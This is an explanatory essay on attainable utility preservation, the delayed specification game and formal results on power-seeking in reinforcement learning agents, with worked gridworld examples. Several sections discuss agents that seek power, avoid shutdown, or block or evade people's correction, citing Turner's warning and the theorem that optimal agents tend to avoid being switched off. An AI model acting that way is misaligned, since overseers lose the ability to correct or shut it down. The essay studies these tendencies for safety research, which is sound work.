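# Attainable utility preservation read as uncertainty about the true reward

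## The penalty, the auxiliary goals and the idea of an uncertain objective

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an artificial agent from doing large, unplanned damage while it carries out a task. The agent receives a reward for the task and a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the method as a contribution to research on side effects, the harms an agent does because nobody thought to forbid them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room.

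The auxiliary goals can also be read as guesses at what the designers really want, and the penalty as a sensible way to act while that remains uncertain. The method's original motivation encourages this reading, since it centers on a correct goal that nobody has yet written down. Whether the reading is right depends on what the penalty computes.

### Attainable utility

AUP comes from reinforcement learning, which describes an agent's situation in terms of states, actions and rewards. At each time step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function assigns a number to what happens.

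Suppose a robot runs a press in a widget factory. Its task is to make one batch of widgets, which earns it 1 point in the step when the batch comes off the press. At each step the robot can wait, run the press at normal speed or overdrive it. The batch takes three steps at normal speed, while overdriving finishes it in one step but burns out the press for good.

Rewards are discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per step, so a point is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step after the current one and 0.81 if it arrives two steps after. Overdriving the press straight away is therefore worth 1, while running it at normal speed for three steps is worth 0.81, so a robot with only this reward to go on overdrives the press and wrecks it.

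The optimal value V*(s), also called attainable utility, is the highest expected discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s for a given reward function. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the batch, V* at the start is 1, and the Q* of waiting is 0.9, because the robot can still overdrive the press one step later.

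Every reward function has its own V* and Q*. A goal that gives 1 point for each step the press is in working order has a V* of 10 at the start (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and a V* of 0 once the press has burnt out. These values measure what the robot could achieve by pursuing that goal, whatever it is doing now.

### The AUP reward

The agent does not maximize the task reward alone. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give, it maximizes the discounted sum of

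R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, no-op) |

Here R is the primary reward, the reward for the assigned task. The designer also supplies an auxiliary set of n reward functions, and Qᵢ* is the optimal action value for the i-th of these. No-op is the action of doing nothing. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and his co-authors chose this so that an agent would not benefit from avoiding its own shutdown. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of the penalty. The comparison is made anew at every step, from the agent's current state, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. In practice the agent uses learned estimates of the Q* values.

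Suppose the factory robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point for every step in which its condition holds.

| Condition | Q* of waiting | Q* of overdriving | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press is in working order | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The press is burnt out | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| The robot is switched on | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The changes add up to 11 and average 3.67. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.37, which lowers the value of overdriving from 1 to 0.63. Normal running leaves all three values the same as waiting would, so there is no penalty and its value stays at 0.81. The robot now makes the batch slowly and doesn't wreck the press, even though its task reward still gives no weight to the press and one of its auxiliary goals rewards wrecking it.

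Turner and colleagues (2019) scale the penalty differently, dividing the sum of the changes by the total ability under inaction, which is the sum of all the Qᵢ*(s, no-op). In the factory that gives 11 divided by 29, or 0.38. They divide because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 doesn't change the best way to pursue each of them, but it makes the unscaled penalty 100 times larger. After scaling, an action that removes all of the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals receives a penalty of exactly λ. In their experiments, reaching the target earned 1 point but ended the episode, and with it all further ability, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. Agents with λ above 1 never finished.

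### Designers who correct their mistakes

Turner and colleagues motivate the formula by describing reward design as a game with many rounds. The designers specify a reward, the agent computes and follows a policy for it, the designers notice what went wrong and correct the reward, and the agent switches to the new one. The agent is judged by its regret over the whole game, which is how far it falls short of the best it could have done under the correct reward. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in the first round adds little regret, but one that breaks expensive equipment also adds regret in later rounds, because correcting the reward function does not repair the equipment.

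The agent should stay able to serve the correct reward, but nobody can tell it what that reward is. AUP tries to protect this ability by preserving the agent's ability to pursue other, auxiliary goals. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that involves making its products, so the correct goal is probably among those hindered. The 2019 paper does not assume that the auxiliary set contains the correct reward, and it presents as a key finding that AUP tends to preserve the ability to pursue that reward even when the set leaves it out.

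The evidence came from gridworlds, small environments laid out like a chessboard. In one of them, the direct path to the target pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate. The AUP agent went around it, although its auxiliary rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1 assigned to the possible states. Turner told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the hope was for the agent to preserve the right objective "accidentally, in some sense". He said that when he wrote the paper, he had no formal account of why random goals should work.

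The 2019 paper remarks that, loosely speaking, λ expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the task reward might be wrong. A designer who trusts the reward sets λ near zero, and a worried designer sets it higher. The connection to belief is loose because λ also depends on the scale of the reward. The paper's appendix shows that if the designer multiplies the task reward by a constant, λ has to be multiplied by the same constant for the agent's behavior to stay the same. A probability would not change if the reward were recorded in cents instead of dollars. λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for changes in ability, and doubt about the task reward is one good reason to set it high.

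### Reward uncertainty

Reward uncertainty in the strict sense is a probability distribution over candidates for the true reward function, each of which is called a value hypothesis. The factory's designers might give a probability of 0.7 to "make the batch and keep the press" and 0.3 to "make the batch fast, since the press is going for scrap anyway". An agent with such a distribution can judge an action by its expected reward across the hypotheses and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, treating the true reward as a hidden variable whose distribution depends on the context and on data about people's preferences. It argues that maximizing the average is not enough when the estimated reward has a large variance, and that in safety-critical settings the system should act conservatively or turn to a human reviewer.

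Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, prefer to read the distribution as describing the designer's uncertainty, though they note that researchers commonly interpret it as the agent's. They attribute the designer's uncertainty to the work that specification takes. A person could in principle write down her preferences, given enough time, but until she has done so she does not know which code would express them. This reading fits the correction story well. It also fits AUP, where the uncertainty is the designer's and affects the agent only through λ and the choice of auxiliary goals. The agent maximizes R_AUP and does not represent any uncertainty about whether R_AUP is correct.

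A distribution over goals can also represent an observer who knows nothing about what an agent wants. Tarsney (2025) uses randomly generated goals this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and requires that the distribution favor no outcome over any other in advance. The random rewards in the first AUP experiments meet that requirement. Tarsney's distribution is mathematically much like a designer's, but it describes what an unknown agent might want rather than what the designer herself wants.

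### Gauge, sample, or reason to consult

A set of goals can measure an agent's abilities even if nobody would want any of those goals achieved. The attainable utility of the goals only has to change when the agent's abilities change. "The press is burnt out" is a poor guess at what a factory owner wants, but it works well enough as part of such a measure. The AUP formula uses its auxiliary set this way, giving all the goals equal weight and never changing the weights in response to evidence. Turner and his co-authors also distinguish their method from robust optimization, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over a feasible set of reward functions. They do not assume that designers can write down such a set. Later work uses auxiliary goals in the same way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the AUP penalty, computed over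 the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, in the ranked objectives of an agent that has to accept correction. Its proofs require only that the auxiliary goals differ from the agent's other objectives.

Treating the goals as a sample of possible true objectives is more demanding than treating them as a gauge, because each goal has to be a plausible candidate and its probability affects what the agent should do. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this view in its delayed specification game, where the agent acts under a distribution of rewards until it learns the true one. Goals that assign random numbers to states are implausible candidates for what a factory owner wants, so good results with them are better evidence for treating the goals as a gauge than as a sample.

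Uncertainty over goals can also give an agent a reason to consult a human. The standard model is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it, an agent that is unsure of its objective can take a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would have been bad, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. The effect weakens if the person is irrational or the agent overconfident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never does best by deferring. Uncertainty can also guide what an agent asks during ordinary tasks. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask about the features of a task that its instructions had left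 unclear. In simulation, this beat a standard method of preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

Consulting someone is useful when the best action under one value hypothesis is not the best under another. The two hypotheses about the press differ on overdriving, so an answer from the owner could change the robot's choice. The value of information is the expected improvement from getting that answer before acting. If the same action were best under both hypotheses, the answer would have no value for that choice, however unsure the robot remained about everything else.

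The AUP penalty does not measure this kind of disagreement, because the absolute value discards the direction of each change. An action that raises the attainable utility of two goals by 5 each gets the same penalty as an action that raises one by 5 and lowers the other by 5, even though only the second action helps one goal and hurts the other.

### Power

Goals seem most likely to agree about power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many projects, while a person under physical restraint has little. The formal version starts from average attainable utility, which is the average of V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions. Suppose each room in a building has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot locked in one room can expect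 1/2 per step. A robot that can choose between two rooms and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, so it has more power. The paper's measure, written POWER, leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest of the average so that it stays finite as the discount factor approaches 1.

Turner said on the AXRP podcast that he began this work to find out why AUP succeeds with random goals. If an agent's abilities to pursue many different goals rise and fall together, measuring its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals can detect a change that would also affect its ability to pursue the correct one.

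Power can help achieve a goal even if the goal doesn't favor taking it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would further many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. A value hypothesis that includes such values can assign a high attainable utility to being rich and a low value to the robbery. A designer's true objective may include many values of this kind, but random rewards over the states of a gridworld include few. Auxiliary goals that nearly all benefit from power are a sensitive measure of it, but they give an agent little to ask about. Do the auxiliary goals, read as value hypotheses, disagree about gaining power?

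## What an agent does when the true objective arrives later

To find out whether value hypotheses disagree about power, we need to know how an agent would act if they really were candidates for its objective. Turner and colleagues model that situation in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They suggest defining a side effect as negative if it reduces the value the agent could still achieve for the true reward function, which the agent doesn't know yet. In their model, the agent learns this function after a delay, and they work out what it should do in the meantime.

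### The delayed specification game

The model is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and an artificial assistant share one reward function that only the human knows. Both know the assistant's prior, a probability distribution D over the possible reward functions. Each reward function assigns a number to every state of the world and depends on nothing else.

In the delayed specification game, the human communicates the whole reward function in a single move at a random time step. Until then the human does nothing, and the assistant has no other way to learn about the reward. It can't ask or infer anything from the human's behavior or from the states it passes through. The human's move has no effect on the rest of the world, and its timing doesn't depend on anything the assistant has done.

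Turner and his co-authors call this picture of the human simplistic, but they point to everyday cases that resemble it. An Uber driver without a passenger does not know which route the next one will want, so she may wait where she can quickly pick up a range of probable customers. An empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders.

Once the assistant knows the reward function, it should follow an optimal policy for that function, and finding one is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The open question is how the assistant should behave before then. The paper calls a rule for this period a prefix policy.

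A robot stands in a hub between two rooms, A and B. It has two equally likely goals. One gives 1 point for each step the robot spends in room A, and the other gives 1 point for each step in room B. Neither gives points for steps in the hub. The robot can enter either room in one step, but it can never leave that room. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the robot is in the hub and knows its goal, it walks into the right room and collects 1 point per step from the next step on, which is worth 9. V* in the hub is therefore 9 for each goal and 9 on average. In room A, V* is 10 for the first goal and 0 for the second, which averages 5. Before it knows its goal, the robot can enter a room and be right half the time, or it can wait in the hub and earn nothing until the human reveals the goal.

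### Average reward before the revelation, power after it

The paper's first main result, Theorem 2.7, splits the value of a prefix policy into two parts. Before the revelation, the assistant has no information about which reward function is true, so its behavior cannot depend on it. Its expected reward in this period is therefore the reward that the average reward function R̄ assigns to the states it visits. In the example, R̄ is 0.5 in either room and 0 in the hub. From the revelation onwards, the assistant acts optimally for the true reward, so its expected reward from then on is the average V* of the state it is in at the revelation.

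The theorem expresses the second part in terms of POWER, which Turner and colleagues had defined in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions R from the distribution D. R(s) is the current state's reward, which POWER leaves out, and the fraction in front converts the sum of future rewards into an average per step. In the hub, POWER is 0.1/0.9 times 9, which is 1. In room A, it is 0.1/0.9 times (5 − 0.5), which is 0.5. A robot in the hub can get the full reward under either goal once it knows which one is right, while a robot in room A can expect only half of it.

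These numbers depend on D, and the 2021 paper notes that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If D put all its probability on the goal of being in room A, that room would have a POWER of 1, the same as the hub, and the robot would lose nothing from the locked door.

If the revelation comes at step t, the value of the policy, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, is

(1 − γ) · [ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER_D(sₜ, γ)

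The theorem averages this over the possible times t and the states that the policy might reach. Suppose the revelation in the two-room building is certain to come at step 3. A robot that waits in the hub gets nothing from the first part and 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.66 from the second. A robot that enters room A immediately gets 0.12 from the first part and 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.33 from the second, for a total of 0.45. Waiting is better here, and stays better if the revelation comes by step 6.

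If the revelation never comes, the second part vanishes and the assistant can do no better than maximize R̄. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), adapting earlier work by Ramachandran and Amir, proves more generally that an agent that has to act under a fixed distribution over rewards maximizes its expected return by treating the average reward function as the true one. In the two-room building, such a robot enters a room at once. So uncertainty about the objective gives an agent extra reason to keep its options open only if it expects to learn more while it can still act on what it learns.

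At the other extreme, R̄ may be the same in every state. The first part is then equal for all policies, and Turner and his co-authors show that the assistant should care only about its discounted POWER at the time of the revelation. This case includes the random goals of the first AUP experiments, which average 0.5 in every state. An assistant with those goals as its prior would have no task before the revelation and would spend that time putting itself in a powerful position. The same holds for any prior when γ is 1, because a finite wait then has no weight relative to an infinite future.

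### A constant chance of revelation

Designers seldom know when they will correct an agent, but they may know roughly how long it takes on average. Turner and his co-authors recommend modeling this with the geometric distribution, in which the correction has the same probability p at every step until it happens. For a given average, this distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The average wait is 1/p steps, so designers who expect to correct the agent after about 20 steps would set p to 0.05. The distribution is also memoryless, which means the expected remaining wait is the same however long the agent has already waited, and the agent's best action depends only on the current state.

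Theorem 2.9 says that under this assumption the assistant can behave, until the revelation, like an ordinary reinforcement learner with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[ V*_R(s) ]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. The reward is a weighted mix of what the state pays on average and how much the assistant could achieve from it if the true goal arrived. The discount factor drops because the waiting period can end at any step. A state five steps ahead matters to the prefix policy only if the assistant is still uninformed by then, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁵. Turner's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the paper, describes the lower discount factor as a surprise.

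The theorem also makes the problem easier to solve. Planning with hidden information is PSPACE-hard in general, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve PSPACE-hard problems. In the version with R′, nothing is hidden from the agent, and efficient methods exist for problems of that kind. Someone still has to compute the average V* of every state, which requires knowing D.

In the two-room building, R′ is 9p in the hub and 0.5(1 − p) + 5p, or 0.5 + 4.5p, in room A. These are equal when p is 1/9, and the robot does better to wait when p is higher. Adding up the discounted rewards from the start gives the same answer.

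| Chance of revelation per step | Average wait in steps | Value of waiting in the hub | Value of entering a room now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.79 | 4.5 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.79 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.36 | 4.5 |

The threshold rises if one goal is more likely than the other. If room A is the right one with probability 0.7, the robot should wait only if p is above 0.26. At a probability of 0.9, it should walk into room A however soon the revelation comes, because the average V* there is 9, as high as in the hub, and the robot also collects some reward there before the revelation.

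The locks also matter, because waiting idle helps only when acting would close off an option. If the door of room B opened from the inside, a robot in that room could still reach room A in two steps. V* in room B would be 10 for one goal and 8.1 for the other, an average of 9.05. Since R̄ is also higher there than in the hub, the robot should go straight to room B for every value of p.

### The odds in place of λ

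None of this looks much like AUP so far, because the formula for R′ contains no penalty and no comparison with doing nothing. Proposition 3.3 in the paper rewrites it. A prefix policy is optimal if it maximizes the reward

R^M(sᵢ) = R̄(sᵢ) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[ V*_R(sᵢ^∅) − V*_R(sᵢ) ]

with the same discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The state at step i is sᵢ, and sᵢ^∅ is the state that the world would have reached by then if the agent had done nothing since the start. If chance plays a part in the world, the formula averages over the states that inaction might have led to.

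This has the general form of the AUP reward, with R̄ in place of the primary reward and the odds p/(1 − p) in place of λ. Turner's dissertation states that, under these assumptions, λ is the odds that the agent learns the true reward function at a given step. The same passage wrongly states that the odds go to infinity as p goes to 0, and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative as designers anticipate later correction. The odds actually go to 0, so an agent that expects to wait a long time puts less weight on what it could do after learning the true reward, just as the robot leaves the hub when p falls below 1/9. The November 2022 workshop version of the paper omits the passage.

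On this account, λ reflects how soon the correction will come. The 2019 paper on AUP loosely connected λ with doubt about the task reward, but in the game D represents that doubt, and the odds stay the same whether the designer is nearly sure of the goal or has no idea. Unlike AUP's λ, the odds also don't depend on the scale of the rewards, since R̄ and V* come from the same reward functions and scale together.

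The comparison with inaction does not change how the agent ranks policies. The agent cannot change what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, so the inaction term at each step is a fixed number. The proof introduces it by subtracting the same constant from the value of every policy. At p = 0.2, for example, the odds are 0.25, and a robot that does nothing stays in the hub, where the average V* is 9. The hub then has a reward of 0, and room A has a reward of 0.5 − 0.25 × (9 − 5) = −0.5. If the inaction term were 5 instead of 9, the hub would have 1 and room A would have 0.5, so the hub would still be ahead by 0.5.

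In AUP, the comparison with inaction can change what the agent does, because it restarts from the agent's current state at every step and the formula takes the absolute value of each difference. Inaction also plays a role in Krakovna et al.'s *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which rewards an agent for its ability to carry out possible future tasks and compares it with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The baseline filters out whatever would have happened anyway, so the agent has no incentive to interfere with events it did not cause. The fixed inaction term in Proposition 3.3 can't do this. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no task of its own can do no better than follow the baseline. According to Turner and his co-authors, that work approximately covers a special case of Theorem 2.9, in which each possible goal is to reach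 one particular state.

The game also differs from AUP in drawing both R̄ and the average V* from a single prior. If that prior were the random auxiliary goals from the AUP experiments, R̄ would be flat and would not resemble the task reward. The task reward would be the average only if the value hypotheses were something like the task reward plus errors that cancel out. That reasonably describes a designer who has got the reward roughly right, but AUP used a different auxiliary set.

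Turner and his co-authors claim only that the two formulas look somewhat similar. They write that they "have not derived any existing approaches as solutions" to the game, and they encourage others to prove when AUP would be a solution. They say that choosing a baseline, and choosing whether to penalize every change or only losses, is still "more of an art than a science". They think, but do not prove, that existing methods produce acceptable prefix policies without depending much on D. That would help, because designers also find D hard to specify.

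### A bonus for power

The game rewards the agent for becoming more able. If the agent's average V* rises above what inaction would have given it, the bracket in Proposition 3.3 becomes negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. With odds of 0.25, raising average V* by 4 earns the agent 1 extra point for each step it keeps the gain while waiting for the true objective. AUP penalizes the same gain because it takes the absolute value of the change. A designer who treats the auxiliary goals as hypotheses about the true reward, and derives the agent's behavior from them, therefore gets an agent that seeks power until it learns its true objective.

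The two-room building shows how disagreement among the hypotheses can lead there. Each room is worth 10 under one goal and 0 under the other, so it is worth waiting to learn which goal is right. The hub has a V* of 9 under both goals, so the robot doesn't need to know which one is right to see that the hub is a good place to stay.

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, so that it can best pursue its current objective. It may also wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

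Neither can happen inside the game, where the timing of the revelation is independent of everything the agent does. Problems arise when somebody uses the formula in a world where the agent's actions affect that timing, because R′ multiplies the average V* of every state by the same p. Suppose the building also had a control room from which the robot could reach both A and B quickly, but where no message could get through. The robot would gain nothing from the room's position while it stayed there, because it would never learn which goal was right. R′ would still give it p times a high average V*. A robot with an accurate model of when messages arrive would count being unable to receive them as a loss.

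How much harm the pursuit of POWER does also depends on where the power comes from. Thorstad points out that an agent has more power in this sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent preparing to benefit humanity or save the whales also gains power by this definition, but it need not disempower anyone. The robot in the hub takes nothing from anybody. The warning applies to environments where the agent's best position comes at the expense of the people who are supposed to correct it. The formula for R′ does not distinguish these environments from ones where the agent gains power at nobody's expense.

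The paper's appendix adds that writing down a desirable motivation, such as trading off the task against future options, doesn't tell anyone how to train an AI system that has it. It describes this training problem as the main technical challenge in alignment.

### AUP on goals it had not seen

Turner and his co-authors also used the game to grade agents in two gridworlds from the earlier work on AUP. In Options, the crate can end up stuck in a corner. In Damage, a human paces from side to side, and the agent should reach the target without bumping into them. The worlds were small enough that the team could write down many possible goals and compute V* exactly for each.

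A plain agent followed the optimal policy for the task reward, which was given for each step on the target. An AUP agent learned its policy with 20 random auxiliary goals, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996. Episodes lasted 20 steps and, unlike in the earlier experiments, did not end when the agent reached the target. The agent could therefore collect the task reward repeatedly for the same penalty, so the task reward was multiplied by 1 − γ to compensate.

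The true goal arrived at step 10. Each agent's score was the discounted reward that the true goal would have given it over the first ten steps, plus the discounted V* for that goal from the state the agent had reached. The test goals were 1,000 random goals that neither agent had seen, an intended goal that gave 1 point for being on the target and subtracted 2 for the side effect, and the negation of that intended goal.

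| AUP agent's score compared with the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference on random goals | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Median difference on random goals | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the intended goal | +472 | +495 |
| Difference on its negation | −2 | −20 |

With γ at 0.996, a random goal can yield at most 250 in total, so the mean lead in Options is about 6% of the maximum. The lead on the intended goal is far larger. A penalty of 2 points per step adds up to 500 over an endless future, so differences of 472 and 495 are what one would expect if the plain agent incurred it indefinitely. The paper describes this result as unsurprising because AUP was designed to pass such tests.

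The negation is more informative. It rewards an agent for causing the side effect that the AUP agent had avoided, yet the AUP agent lost very little. It missed up to 2 points per step for the first ten steps, but could still cause the side effect once it learned that this was wanted. The plain agent could not switch to the intended goal in the same way, because it could not undo what it had done. Designers have a lot of room for error when an agent can still serve both a goal and its opposite.

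The experiment was mainly a check on the score. AUP was already known to avoid these side effects, so a good measure of side effects should favor it. Under random goals, the score clearly favored AUP in Options but not in Damage, where AUP did better on slightly fewer than half of the goals. The paper describes the reason for this difference as unclear. At least in this gridworld, whether the agent had bumped into a person barely affected its score under random goals.

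The results only indirectly support reading AUP as a response to reward uncertainty. The paper compares AUP with the plain agent and reports no score for an agent that solves the game. Under independent random goals, that agent would maximize its POWER and disregard the target. The value of λ came from the earlier AUP experiments, not from the odds of correction. The paper also mentions that a version of AUP without the absolute value produced the same prefix policies, so the scores can't show whether penalizing gains in ability helps or hurts.

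### Later work on late and uncertain objectives

Later research has relaxed several of the game's assumptions, including the rule that the assistant learns everything at once. In most assistance games, the assistant learns from the human's actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales such games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, which the assistant cannot observe directly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human acts first at every step, and the assistant updates its beliefs after seeing that action and before choosing its own.

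An agent that receives evidence gradually can act sooner. If the robot in the hub saw someone carrying tools towards room A and this raised the probability of that room to 0.9, it would have no reason to wait until it was certain. It could also look for more evidence, whereas in the delayed game it can only wait in a good position.

*Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) develops a similar objective for household robots that receive their tasks one at a time. The robot minimizes the cost of its current task plus the expected cost of the next one, which it draws from a distribution of likely tasks. Asked to clear a table, the robot puts the plate in the sink, where it will need to be for a later cleaning task, although the desk is closer. When the robot has no task, it minimizes only the expected future cost, which *Anticipatory Planning* calls preparation. This matches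 the delayed game with a flat R̄, where only position matters.

In a simulated world of colored blocks, anticipation lowered total cost by 5%, and preparation lowered it by 11%. In *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning*, Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) then found larger reductions in continuous spaces. The average cost per task fell by 32.7% when robots navigated among movable obstacles and by 16.7% when they loaded cabinets. When the robots had time to prepare, it fell by 83.1% and 22.3%, respectively.

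These figures are good evidence that preserving future abilities helps when new tasks are coming. They are weaker evidence about a misspecified reward, because the robot's current task is exactly what its owner wants and the only uncertainty is about later tasks. The robots also have a realistic prior. In the 2023 paper, the task distribution was written by hand, with 20 to 25 tasks per environment, and a neural network was trained to estimate the expected cost. A designer who can't say what she wants has no such list of tasks to start from.

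The delayed game counts only the assistant's own future ability, not that of others who share its space. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) tests the effect of including others in a simulated restaurant where one robot can use the stove, another can wash up and a third can serve. A "selfish" planner considers only the future tasks of the robot that is acting, as the delayed game does, while a "courteous" one adds up the expected costs for all three.

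When told to clear a table, the selfish cleaner leaves the dirty bowl on a shared surface, where it gets in the way and forces the others to ask for help, while the courteous cleaner washes it first. Courteous planning cut the total cost by 20.5% compared with robots that did not plan ahead, and by 6.7% compared with selfish ones. The advantage over selfish planning disappeared when asking for help had no cost. In another test, the cleaner had no tasks of its own, so a selfish robot would not have moved. The courteous cleaner used the little time it had between the others' tasks to tidy up, which reduced the average cost of their tasks from 507 to 263 seconds.

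Researchers have made the same change to measures of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that still considers a wide variety of possible goals but measures how well people can achieve them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such a measure from each person's ability to attain each of their possible goals, which may change over time, and aggregates it across people and into the future. A robot with this objective gets credit for standing in the hub only if being there improves other people's options.

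## Why most auxiliary goals agree that power is useful

The two goals in the two-room building favor different final locations for the robot, but the hub is a good place to wait under either goal. Such overlap is common because having more options rarely lowers attainable utility.

### The best of a larger set

V* is a maximum over all the policies open to the agent. If the agent gains new policies and keeps all its old ones, the old best policy is still available, so V* stays the same or rises for every reward function. A factory robot that receives a key to the storeroom can leave it unused, so the key doesn't lower V* for making widgets, and it raises V* for tidying the storeroom.

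Turner and colleagues write this, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, as

V*_R(s) = max over f in F(s) of f · r

Each f lists the discounted number of visits one policy makes to each state. F(s) is the set of these lists for all policies when starting from s, and r lists the reward of each state. The product f · r multiplies each state's visits by its reward and adds the results. If F(s) contains every list in another state's set, V* is at least as high in s as in that other state for every reward function.

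A designer who wants some disagreement in the auxiliary set might add the negation of every goal. Suppose a goal's rewards for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0.5. Its negation's rewards are then −1, 0 and −0.5.

| Outcomes within reach | V* for the goal | V* for its negation |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 1 | −1 |
| The third only | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The goal and its negation rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but an agent that starts with only the first outcome and gains access to all three loses nothing on the goal and gains 1 on the negation. The two values add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes the agent can reach, so their sum measures how much the agent can change the result.

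Tarsney proves a version of the argument for agents that maximize expected utility and have randomly generated goals. From each position, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others as well, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might when an agent gets more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set.

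Results like these can seem trivial. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that an ability is never a drawback if you give up nothing to have it, and that this is as true of birthday candles as of power. Tarsney answers that his results also show when an agent would accept some risk to reach the larger set. But he concedes that real choices seldom have this form, because nearly every action rules out something that another would have left open.

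### Majorities among permuted goals

Suppose a hall has two doors that lock behind the robot. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to rooms B and C, and the robot can move freely between them. Going right leaves the robot with more choice but cuts it off from A, so the argument from the maximum does not apply. If a goal's reward is highest in A, the left door is better for that goal.

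Turner and his co-authors show that the right door is still best for most goals. Any goal assigns a reward to each room, such as 3 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C. If the robot is patient enough, only the reward in the room it settles in matters. There are six ways to distribute the three rewards among the rooms. The highest reward is in A in two of them, and in B or C, behind the right door, in the other four.

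Their proof pairs goals instead of counting every case. Whenever the left door is strictly best for some goal, swapping the rewards of A and B produces a goal for which the right door is strictly best. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals favor the right door as the left. Room C then adds more goals that favor the right door.

In the paper, "most" therefore means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favor one action as strictly favor the other. The split could be even, and indifferent goals don't count. The claim also doesn't determine which action is best for a particular goal. A robot with 3 points waiting in room A should go left, whatever the other permutations favor. The majorities can also consist of different goals, so shutdown may have less POWER than one room for most goals, and that room less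 than another for most goals, without both being true for most goals.

The result for doors like these requires the futures behind one door to contain a copy of the futures behind the other, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Irregular chance events can easily prevent this match. The agent must also be unable to reach the states behind the doors in any other way. The theorems assume a finite environment whose state the agent can observe, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that behaves optimally.

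If the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, only the places where it could end up matter. This leads to the paper's best-known conclusion, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot must end up either switched off or in one of ten rooms, with a different reward for each outcome. Across all the ways of reassigning those rewards among the eleven outcomes, being switched off is best in one out of eleven. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach a single "game over" state by walking into a ghost but thousands of other long-run patterns by staying alive, so staying alive is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Turner and his co-authors also expect optimal agents to tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it strictly reduces what they can still do.

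The random goals from the first AUP experiments fit the theory especially well. Each state's reward came independently from the same range, so permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. The paper's appendix shows that for distributions like this the comparison holds without the qualification "most". In the hall with two doors, POWER is 1/2 in room A and 2/3 in the right-hand rooms. Going right is better for two thirds of the random goals. For the other third, going left is better despite offering less choice, because room A has the highest reward.

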